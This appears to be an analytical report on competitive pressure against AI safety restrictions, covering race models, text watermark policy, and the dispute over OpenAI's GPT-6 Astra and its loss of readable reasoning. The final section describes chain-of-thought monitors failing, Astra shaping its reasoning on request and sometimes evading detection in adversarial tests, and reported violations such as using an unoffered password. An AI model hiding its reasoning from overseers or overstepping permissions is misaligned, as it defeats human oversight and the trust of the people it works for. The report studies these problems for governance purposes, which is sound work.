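*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

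A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start at s = 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. It also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to cut safety, and its rival has the same reason. They stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

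In general, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster rises to 80% with five teams instead of two, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

The size of the penalty affects the outcome through µ, which measures how much the teams' capabilities vary compared with what a team gains by abandoning all precautions. Raising µ from 1 to 2 is enough for both teams to choose complete safety. A filter that adds 1% to the computation required is therefore unlikely to decide a race in which the competitors differ much more in talent and hardware.

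In this model, the teams are less safe when they know more about one another. If both capabilities are public, the risk in the two-team example rises from one half to two thirds, because the leader can adopt only as much safety as its lead allows, and the average lead is one third.

The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas AI developers sell competing products year after year. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more competitors make things worse. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect that achieving it will leave them worse off.

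### When competitors can hold back together

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, ask when companies would cooperate instead. The table gives invented payoffs for a company deciding whether to keep a restriction.

| | Rival keeps it | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | 10 | 4 |
| Company drops it | 12 | 5 |

The company earns more by dropping the restriction, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop it and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it.

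Now suppose a company that drops the restriction alone loses 3 through fines or damage to its reputation, which lowers the 12 to 9. If p is the probability that the rival keeps the restriction, keeping it pays when

10p + 4(1 − p) > 9p + 5(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 50%. If engineers also reduce the penalty, so that a company that keeps the restriction alone earns 4.9 instead of 4, p only has to exceed about 9%, which means companies need much less trust in one another.

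Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, each corresponding to part of this calculation: confidence that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that defects alone, and a large loss when everyone defects. They think that drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulation, liability and customers penalise them for unsafe products. They also expect a single-round calculation like this one to be too pessimistic, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate.

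Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, see the same problem with keeping reasoning readable. Most leading American developers appear to value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to accept a performance penalty to preserve it without assurance that competitors will do the same. Davies and Bearman want developers to provide that assurance by regularly reporting a common set of indicators. Their proposal is consistent with the work of Armstrong and colleagues, who consider teams that learn how capable their rivals are rather than how careful they are.

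Secrecy about capabilities can also be harmful when companies are able to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Two equally advanced firms are better off pacing themselves together if the yearly risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up. If profits grew by 10% a year with racing and 5% with pacing, the threshold would be a risk of about 5% a year.

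Each firm must also resist the temptation to pull ahead. An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by changing course alone. Only racing is stable when risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can persist in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The firms consider only their own lost profits, so a danger that harmed the public but left them in business would not restrain them.

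### How people behave in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play the role of companies in two-player races. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more units per round, whatever the rival did. The player ahead at the end won 100 units but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

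The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers found that people responded to their rival. If a player was level in the race and had just chosen safely, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the player's odds of choosing unsafely by about 1.8.

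The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The experiment somewhat supports the idea that companies match a rival's cuts. It doesn't test what people do when the harm falls on others, because the players risked only their own winnings.

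### Converting an overhead into time

Computing gets cheaper so quickly that a developer can soon recover a modest overhead. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. An overhead can then be expressed as the time it takes for progress to cancel it:

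time in years = ln(1 + overhead) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

For the 23.7% that Anthropic's first chemical-weapons filter added, this is 0.213/2.565, or 0.083 years, about a month. For the later system's roughly 1%, it is about a day and a half. These conversions are this report's calculations, not Epoch AI's.

Roodman and Bye also found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table shows the effect of this slowdown.

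| Added computing | Cost falls 13-fold a year | 75-fold | 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days | 0.8 days | 2.3 days |
| 20% | 26 days | 15 days | 43 days |
| 23.7% | 30 days | 18 days | 50 days |
| 100% | 99 days | 59 days | 163 days |

Other measurements show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving AIME mathematics problems fell 3.23-fold a year. At that rate, the month would be about 66 days instead.

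The developer stays a month behind for as long as it keeps the restriction, and an unrestricted rival with the same technology can do the same work for 19% less. That difference could decide which of two nearly identical products a customer buys. But a developer whose model is several months ahead could keep the restriction and still lead.

A performance penalty can be converted into a monetary cost only if the developer can recover the lost performance by spending more. Some restrictions lower the best performance the model can reach, however much the developer spends. A format that leaves no room for reasoning does this on hard problems. Requiring readable reasoning might do it too, if latent reasoning turned out to solve problems that written reasoning couldn't.

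A restriction that caps a model's performance can lose a developer much more business than one that only adds computing overhead. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each buyer has a minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. If a company needs software that handles 90% of its insurance claims correctly, and a restriction caps the model at 85%, no discount will win that customer. Cheaper computing won't help either until the developer raises the cap.

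The customers a developer loses this way may be the most valuable. Du finds that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models but show no clear decline for flagship models, which suggests that many customers keep paying for the best performance available. The OpenRouter study suggests that customers tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem, so a developer whose model solves it later may not win them back.

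### Restrictions that pay for themselves

Some restrictions, most clearly structured output, make a model more attractive to buyers. *State of AI* warns that models without reliable formats for calling tools risk falling behind with business customers. A developer that dropped structured output to gain a few points of accuracy would probably lose sales, even if nobody used the format for oversight.

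Readable reasoning can also help users, if they are allowed to see it. A programmer may notice that the model misread an instruction or stopped too early, and can then correct the prompt. A model that scores slightly lower on benchmarks could therefore be more useful in practice. Korbak and colleagues point out that reading the reasoning also helps developers notice flawed tests, such as those where the model has memorised the answers or the testing software has a bug.

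These benefits may not be enough to protect readable reasoning. The evidence that users value it is mostly anecdotal, and developers have reasons to hide the reasoning, including the risk that competitors will train models on it. Korbak and colleagues add that showing the reasoning to users could backfire, because a company might then train it to look inoffensive. Users and overseers also want different things from the reasoning. A summary of why a program failed may satisfy a programmer without revealing whether the model tried to cheat.

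### What the argument predicts

Text watermarks can be used to test this argument in a case where the performance penalty is small. A distortion-free watermark barely reduces an ordinary chatbot's performance, so if performance were the main obstacle, most large developers should have adopted one. If they haven't, they probably have another reason, such as customers who don't want anyone to trace their text. Internal documents and public explanations can show which reason the companies gave. If the argument is right, companies will also accept a watermark more readily once a law requires their rivals to use one.

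Requiring a model's reasoning to stay readable could limit how capable the model can become, which makes it a useful test of the argument that performance penalties push developers to drop restrictions. Suppose a developer finds that more latent reasoning makes its model substantially better. If the argument is right, the developer will release the model even while admitting that it is harder to monitor, buyers will reward it, and rivals will follow. The argument would be weakened if the developer lost customers over the change or reversed it, or if rivals kept their models' reasoning readable without losing business.

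## What companies and lawmakers did about text watermarks

OpenAI had a text watermark for ChatGPT ready by mid-2023 but did not release it, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024, citing internal documents and unnamed sources. According to the article's opening, as reproduced by the news site OODA Loop, OpenAI's staff had debated the project for about two years, and one source said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI did not announce a default text watermark for ChatGPT until October 2026, after the European Union had made marking compulsory.

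### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

*OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT detector*, a newsletter summary of the Journal's article, lists the watermark as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT has written enough new text. That figure can't be compared with the detection rates in the laboratory studies without the length of the passages and the rate of false alarms. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had tested the watermark and found no loss of quality in ChatGPT's writing. Employees involved in the test concluded that this result weakened the company's case for not watermarking its text.

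OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put images and audio first because it considered them riskier. The text watermark survived small edits but not thorough rewriting, so people with bad intentions could easily evade it. OpenAI also worried about false positives, since even a low rate produces many errors across a large volume of text.

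Suppose a school system checks 100,000 essays, of which 10,000 came from ChatGPT. A detector that catches 95% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 9,500 correct flags and 900 false ones, so about one flagged student in twelve is innocent. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one flagged student in a hundred would be innocent.

OpenAI's remaining concern was that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for people who aren't native English speakers. Ordinary AI-text classifiers have been criticised for wrongly flagging these people's own writing. A watermark detector would correctly identify ChatGPT's help, but readers might treat that help as cheating, and a more accurate detector would not prevent this.

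Columbia Journalism Review reports that in summer 2023 the White House got several companies, including OpenAI and Google, to commit voluntarily to developing ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks. The detailed commitments covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI could honour them without watermarking ChatGPT's text.

### What the user survey can prove

Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quotes the Wall Street Journal on two surveys from April 2023. OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey, in which people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. It also surveyed ChatGPT users, 69% of whom believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

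The two results are compatible because teachers, editors and readers get most of the benefit of a watermark, while most of the drawbacks fall on the people whose text carries it. According to the argument about competition, a developer loses by keeping a restriction in this situation.

The survey of users is weak evidence about how much business OpenAI would have lost. It recorded what people said they would do, when they had nothing at stake in their answers. The reported answer, "less", could mean anything from asking one fewer question a month to cancelling a subscription. If 30% of users with average habits cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%, but if they all left, it would fall by 30%.

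The survey doesn't show why respondents answered as they did. They may have expected worse writing, feared a false accusation, or wanted to pass off ChatGPT's work as their own. The question also described a company that watermarks its text while a rival does not, so the answers don't predict what users would do if every major chatbot watermarked its text.

The survey's effect on OpenAI is better documented. According to the Journal, senior staff who met in June 2024 agreed that the watermark worked well, but the survey still influenced the discussion, and they wanted to look for methods users would object to less. The fear of losing users therefore helped to delay the release, whether or not those users would have left. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, also named concerns about OpenAI's business model as the likely reason. OpenAI's update did not mention losing users. The reasons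 it did give may have been sincere, and the reporting can't show how much each reason mattered.

### The cost of being detectable

In OpenAI's own test, watermarking ChatGPT's text had almost no effect on its quality. A user can still have a good reason to avoid watermarked text, even if it is just as well written.

Detectability harms a user only if someone checks for AI and disapproves, whereas worse text harms the user regardless. A student at a school that bans AI therefore has much more to lose from detection than a programmer whose employer pays for it. Engineers can reduce the loss of quality by designing a better watermark, but users who want to hide AI help stand to lose more as watermarks become more reliably detectable.

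OpenAI now offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for groups such as regulators, media, researchers and educational organisations. Restricting access reduces the watermark's drawbacks for users but also makes it less useful to the public. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

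A watermark can also expose people who used AI in ways the law doesn't require anyone to mark. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can flag text the model only proofread, which the EU's AI Act exempts from marking. Anthropic (2026) replies in *How Claude's text watermark works* that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a lightly corrected text may contain too few of them for the watermark to be detected. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so someone who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will get a marked text, even though all the ideas are their own. This is close to the harm OpenAI described in 2024.

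Some people object to watermarks even if the text is just as good and nobody checks for the watermark. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) attacks letting a hidden key influence word choice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. A developer can lose customers over that belief even if it is wrong, and a better watermark won't win them back if they don't trust the tests.

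### Google's decision and its rivals' positions in 2026

Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, when no law required it and ChatGPT had no text watermark. OpenAI's survey had asked about this situation, in which one company watermarks its text and a competitor does not. Google released the code that October, and InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) notes that developers can use it with software from Hugging Face.

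Google's decision to watermark Gemini's text is strong evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a developer from marking its text, but weaker evidence that users don't mind. Google's large test on Gemini measured users' ratings but not whether users left. At first the public also had no tool for checking Gemini's text, so few users had reason to fear detection. Google may also have had less to lose than OpenAI, whose chatbot was more popular.

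Releasing the code made it easier for rivals to follow. Anthropic's watermark, announced in August 2026, is a version of SynthID-Text. InfoQ describes it as a green-list watermark, which adds a bonus to some tokens, but Anthropic's account is the better authority. The difference matters because the standard version of SynthID-Text is distortion-free. Anthropic says its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gives no figures. It also cites Google's test on Gemini. Neither company's testing was of a kind that would reveal the errors Rieff and colleagues found in medical reasoning that still reached the right answer.

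Anthropic says it watermarks text to comply with the AI Act. It applies the mark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through other companies' cloud services, because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. By late 2026 it had extended the mark to many models released before the law took effect.

OpenAI's choice is more revealing because it limited the watermark by region. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 October, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would carry a watermark in the EU within weeks, with no change to the default elsewhere. It also reports that businesses using OpenAI's models through its API could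 turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default.

The new watermark, textGrain, is meant to leave more variety than some earlier designs. In *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"* (Fan [樊], 2026), an interview for China Science Daily, Xiang Li, the textGrain paper's first author, explains it with a sentence about the weather. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the chance of "warm" is still 50%.

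Under Aaronson's method, a fixed key and context would determine the word, which is a divergence of ln 2 (0.69 nats) from the model's own distribution. In Li's example, the divergence for each key is 0.08 nats. The model can still give different answers to the same question, but each word provides weaker evidence of the watermark. TextGrain measures how much it reduces this variation and keeps the reduction within a set limit.

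Fan reports that OpenAI found no practically meaningful drop in performance on several benchmarks when it watermarked the output of Astra, one of its most capable models. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which is expected in theory because the text has low entropy.

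OpenAI had tests showing little or no loss of quality in both 2024 and 2026, but it introduced a default watermark only where a law required one. Loss of quality can't explain that pattern. The disadvantages of being detectable can, but so can OpenAI's stated doubts about reliability and fairness, which also apply outside Europe.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are divided over the EU's code of practice on marking. Mistral, a French company, signed it and published its own watermark on 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a distortion-free design that uses several hidden keys to preserve variety, and reports detection rates of 91–95% with 0.1% false positives. Meta also signed, but warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. DeepSeek, Alibaba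 and Moonshot, three leading Chinese open-weight developers, do not appear on the European Commission's list of signatories, but signing is voluntary, so their absence doesn't prove they break the law.

### Marking rules in Europe, China and California

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers of systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content", as quoted by United Nations University. They must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, the method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the limits of each kind of content. The law therefore doesn't require a perfect text watermark. A provider that breaks the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

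The duty to mark output took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act that summer, gave systems already on the EU market before that date until 2 December, while newer ones had to comply immediately (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The extension covered most of the chatbots people were using that summer. OpenAI made its announcement about two months before the December deadline.

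The code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. Slaughter and May, a law firm, explains that it generally requires several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Signed metadata can travel with a document file, but text copied from a chat window doesn't carry it, so a watermark in the words themselves is the layer most likely to survive. PLMJ, another law firm, adds that under the code, logging is a complement suited to text. The provider keeps records to check text against, but this isn't enough on its own. A provider that doesn't sign the code must show that its alternative is adequate, and each country's regulator may judge it separately.

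China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text. A service must normally show a visible notice in or around AI-generated text, and it must add hidden information to the metadata of generated files. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. A notice beside an answer doesn't change which words the model chooses, so it doesn't affect quality, but a user can easily leave it out when copying the text. A provider may also omit the visible notice if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but the provider must then keep records for at least six months.

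California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool for them, but it doesn't cover text. The legislature postponed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

| Rule | Start | Does it cover text? | What providers must do with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Yes | Add a machine-readable mark |
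| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Show a visible notice and add metadata to files |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, as amended | No | Nothing |

Of the three rules, only the European one gives companies a strong reason to change how their models pick words. OpenAI's default setting varies by region in a way that closely matches where that rule applies.

### Unmarked models under a common duty

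A legal duty changes a company's incentives more than damage to its reputation would. In the invented payoffs used earlier, a company that kept a restriction earned 10 if its rival kept it too and 4 if not, while a company that dropped it earned 12 or 5. A fine of 3 for dropping the restriction lowers those last two figures to 9 and 2. Keeping it is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the company no longer has to trust the rival.

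Unmarked models weaken this result. Suppose a company that watermarks its text loses d in earnings because some users switch to unmarked models that no regulator can effectively control. If its rival also complies, the company earns 10 − d by keeping the watermark and 9 by dropping it, so it earns more by complying only if d is less than 1. A larger fine would make compliance worthwhile at a larger d, but the company would still lose those users.

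Such models are easy to find. According to InfoQ, engineers who run downloaded weights on their own machines control how the software picks tokens, and therefore whether it adds a watermark. In November 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a laptop. The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't apply to Article 50, so the duty can legally cover an open-source system, but a regulator can't easily inspect the text a model generates on a private person's laptop.

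Lawmakers could put the duty on those who develop or host downloadable models. PLMJ reports that the EU code recommends building watermarking into the model itself, which might preserve it in downloaded copies. That would change the model's weights and not only how tokens are sampled, so the guarantee behind a distortion-free watermark wouldn't automatically apply. In 2027, California will start barring platforms that host downloadable generative systems from knowingly offering ones without the required disclosures. The rule applies only to the kinds of content the state already covers, which don't include text.

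Unmarked text can also come from hosted services. Because OpenAI leaves the choice to its API customers, a small company could build a writing tool on an OpenAI model and leave the watermark off. If the tool serves people in the EU, that company may be responsible under the law, but regulators would have to watch thousands of small providers instead of a few large ones.

The commercial loss is probably much smaller than the survey's 30% suggests. The survey asked about a rival chatbot without a watermark. People in the EU who now want unmarked text may have to run a model at home, find an obscure service or accept weaker answers, and most people who use a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets have no reason to do any of that. Better evidence could come from the United States, where Claude's text carries a watermark and ChatGPT's normally does not. If many customers care about detectability,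 Claude should lose more writing users than programmers there, though changes in the models would make the effect hard to isolate.

Even if watermarking loses a company few customers, it could greatly weaken oversight, because the people most willing to switch include those with the most to hide, such as someone running a disinformation campaign. Brookings expects watermarks to work mainly on text from popular models and to be of limited use when the stakes are high. A common duty to watermark can therefore be affordable for large companies while the text overseers most want to trace comes from elsewhere.

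## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over readable reasoning

European law now requires companies to watermark text, but developers have mostly decided for themselves whether a model's reasoning stays readable. In July 2025, about forty researchers tried to influence that decision with a position paper on chains of thought (Korbak et al.). The group included staff from the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as from UK AISI.

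Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability and to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety reports that companies release with new models. According to The Next Web, they also wanted developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They set no minimum score, and in their abstract they recommend only that developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability.

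In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, its new model GPT-6 Astra set off a public dispute between Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who both co-wrote the paper.

### How a looped transformer works

At the start of September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, but *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, thinks Astra is highly likely to use looping.

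Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026:

1. The model turns each token of the input into a list of numbers.
2. It passes these numbers up through 22 transformer blocks, usually called layers, each with its own weights.
3. An ordinary model would now calculate the next-token distribution. Nanbeige instead sends the results back to the first block and runs them through the same 22 blocks again.
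4. After the second pass, it calculates the distribution and draws a token.

The model therefore has the depth of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. This saves memory, but each pass takes as much computing as the same number of ordinary layers would. The model also has to keep separate intermediate results for each pass, so it saves no memory on those.

The best reason to loop is that the model learns slightly more from the same amount of compute. Raschka cites *SMELT* (2026), which compared looped and ordinary models of roughly equal size, compute per token and memory for intermediate results. *SMELT* estimated from fitted curves that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. A developer that refused to loop would therefore need about 7% to 22% more compute. Kahn gives a much larger reduction, 50% to 90%, but does not name the studies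 behind it, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the compute that each extra pass uses.

Kahn also writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. That is wrong, because looping happens between one token and the next. A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, but it can do more computation before each token.

How much that matters depends on the number of loops. In the earlier example of scrambling a number 10,000 times, an ordinary 100-layer model that does one step per layer has to write about 100 intermediate results. If it runs its layers twice per token, it needs to write about 50, so an overseer can still follow the calculation at regular intervals. If it runs them 100 times per token, it can finish without writing any intermediate results.

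### The fear of a precedent

Greenblatt wrote on X that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about looping was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He pointed out that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to find out what had happened.

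The term "redline" overstates what the developers had accepted. The position paper asked them to weigh monitorability against other aims and did not forbid any architecture. Adler also wrote before Pachocki had said anything about how far OpenAI had taken the technique.

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the models that might follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Looping makes this easier because it separates depth from size. A developer may be able to train a looped model with few loops and run it with more, whereas deepening an ordinary model requires training a new one with more layers.

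Researchers have already done this on a small scale. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which Raschka also discusses, describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that was trained on randomly chosen numbers of loops. Users could then choose 8, 32 or 64 loops per token. Performance mostly levelled off after about eight loops on a test of everyday common sense, but kept improving beyond that on school mathematics and programming. More loops therefore helped most on problems where an overseer would want to see the working.

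There are also technical reasons to keep the number of passes low. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes brought only small further gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, uses four. Both models are small, so they are weak evidence about whether many passes would be worthwhile in a model of Astra's size.

### Pachocki's reply and the argument from depth

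Pachocki answered that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that readable reasoning was fragile and that the trend was negative, but attributed this to "reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". This worry fits the theory of races, in which a company has more reason to drop a precaution if it believes its rivals have dropped it.

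If his figure is right, Astra can do at most twice as many dependent steps between tokens as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is far fewer than the critics feared. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of steps. The statement also doesn't limit OpenAI's later models.

There is a strong case for judging a model by its total depth. A 50-layer model that runs its layers twice can do no more dependent steps per token than a 100-layer model that runs them once, so there is little reason to object to only one of them. Raschka points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers and no loops. A rule against looping would still let developers add hidden depth by adding ordinary layers, which is more expensive.

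Raschka goes further and doubts that shorter reasoning is a problem in itself. A better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, just as a well-prepared student needs less scrap paper in an exam. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable as a result.

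But *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna. What a more capable model leaves out may include both wasted effort and reasoning that a monitor needs.

There is little direct evidence on whether hidden recurrence shortens written reasoning. Raschka describes *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), which used a related design that passes the model's internal state from one token to the next. In a base model with a billion parameters, the design shortened reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The experiment did not test whether the shorter reasoning was a less accurate record of how the model reached its answers.

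### What the system card found

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the dispute began to spread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary of the launch, lists this decrease among the most important things to know.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using three kinds of monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, also generally did worse on Astra. A monitor that read only actions and final answers did better on Astra, though OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

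Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning. Astra's chains of thought often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed for longer chains in three of the test environments but remained in two others. One of these two was a set of health questions. Changing the question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning presented them as if the model had reached them independently, so more text would not have helped an overseer there.

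Astra is also better at following instructions about its own reasoning, such as to write it only in lower case. OpenAI calls this controllability and treats it as a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for other reasons. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection in adversarial tests, Astra sometimes succeeded.

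OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, which grew during reinforcement learning. It is also fairly confident that no part of the training put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it. But looping could have contributed to the fall in monitorability even if it had no effect on controllability. Most of that fall came from shorter reasoning, and a model that can compute more between tokens needs to write less.

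The company said it released the model anyway because its tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI staff, an automatic monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol.

A weakness of this argument is that a model that writes less about what it is doing could be flagged less often even if it behaves no better, because the monitor has less to flag. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the examples OpenAI published involve visible actions, such as using a password the user had not offered, and Astra's actions were no harder to monitor than Sol's. But a developer that accepts lower monitorability because a model seems better behaved needs evidence of good behaviour that doesn't depend on the same monitoring.

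### Erosion that nobody chose

A November study supports much of what Pachocki said, and it fits his description of the one he had promised to write about. OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought as their base models get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Pachocki co-wrote the study, as did Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who was working at OpenAI at the time.

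The link with pretraining makes sense because much of the text a model learns from contains a question or calculation followed directly by the result. To predict the result well, the model has to work it out in the single pass before the result appears. Training that improves prediction therefore also rewards silent reasoning, whether or not developers want it.

The study also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This is compatible with Pachocki's statement if he meant that the trend would continue without such changes, but not if he meant that architecture makes no difference. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the link with pretraining and argues that looping can add to the effect.

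UK AISI measured Astra's silent reasoning by having the model answer competition mathematics problems without written working. Its measure was the time a strong student would need to solve problems that Astra gets right half the time. The table shows UK AISI's two estimates and one from another group.

| Estimate | Earlier models | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, September 2026 | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.9 minutes |
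| UK AISI, December 2026 | up to about 6 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* | not given | probably 15 to 40 minutes |

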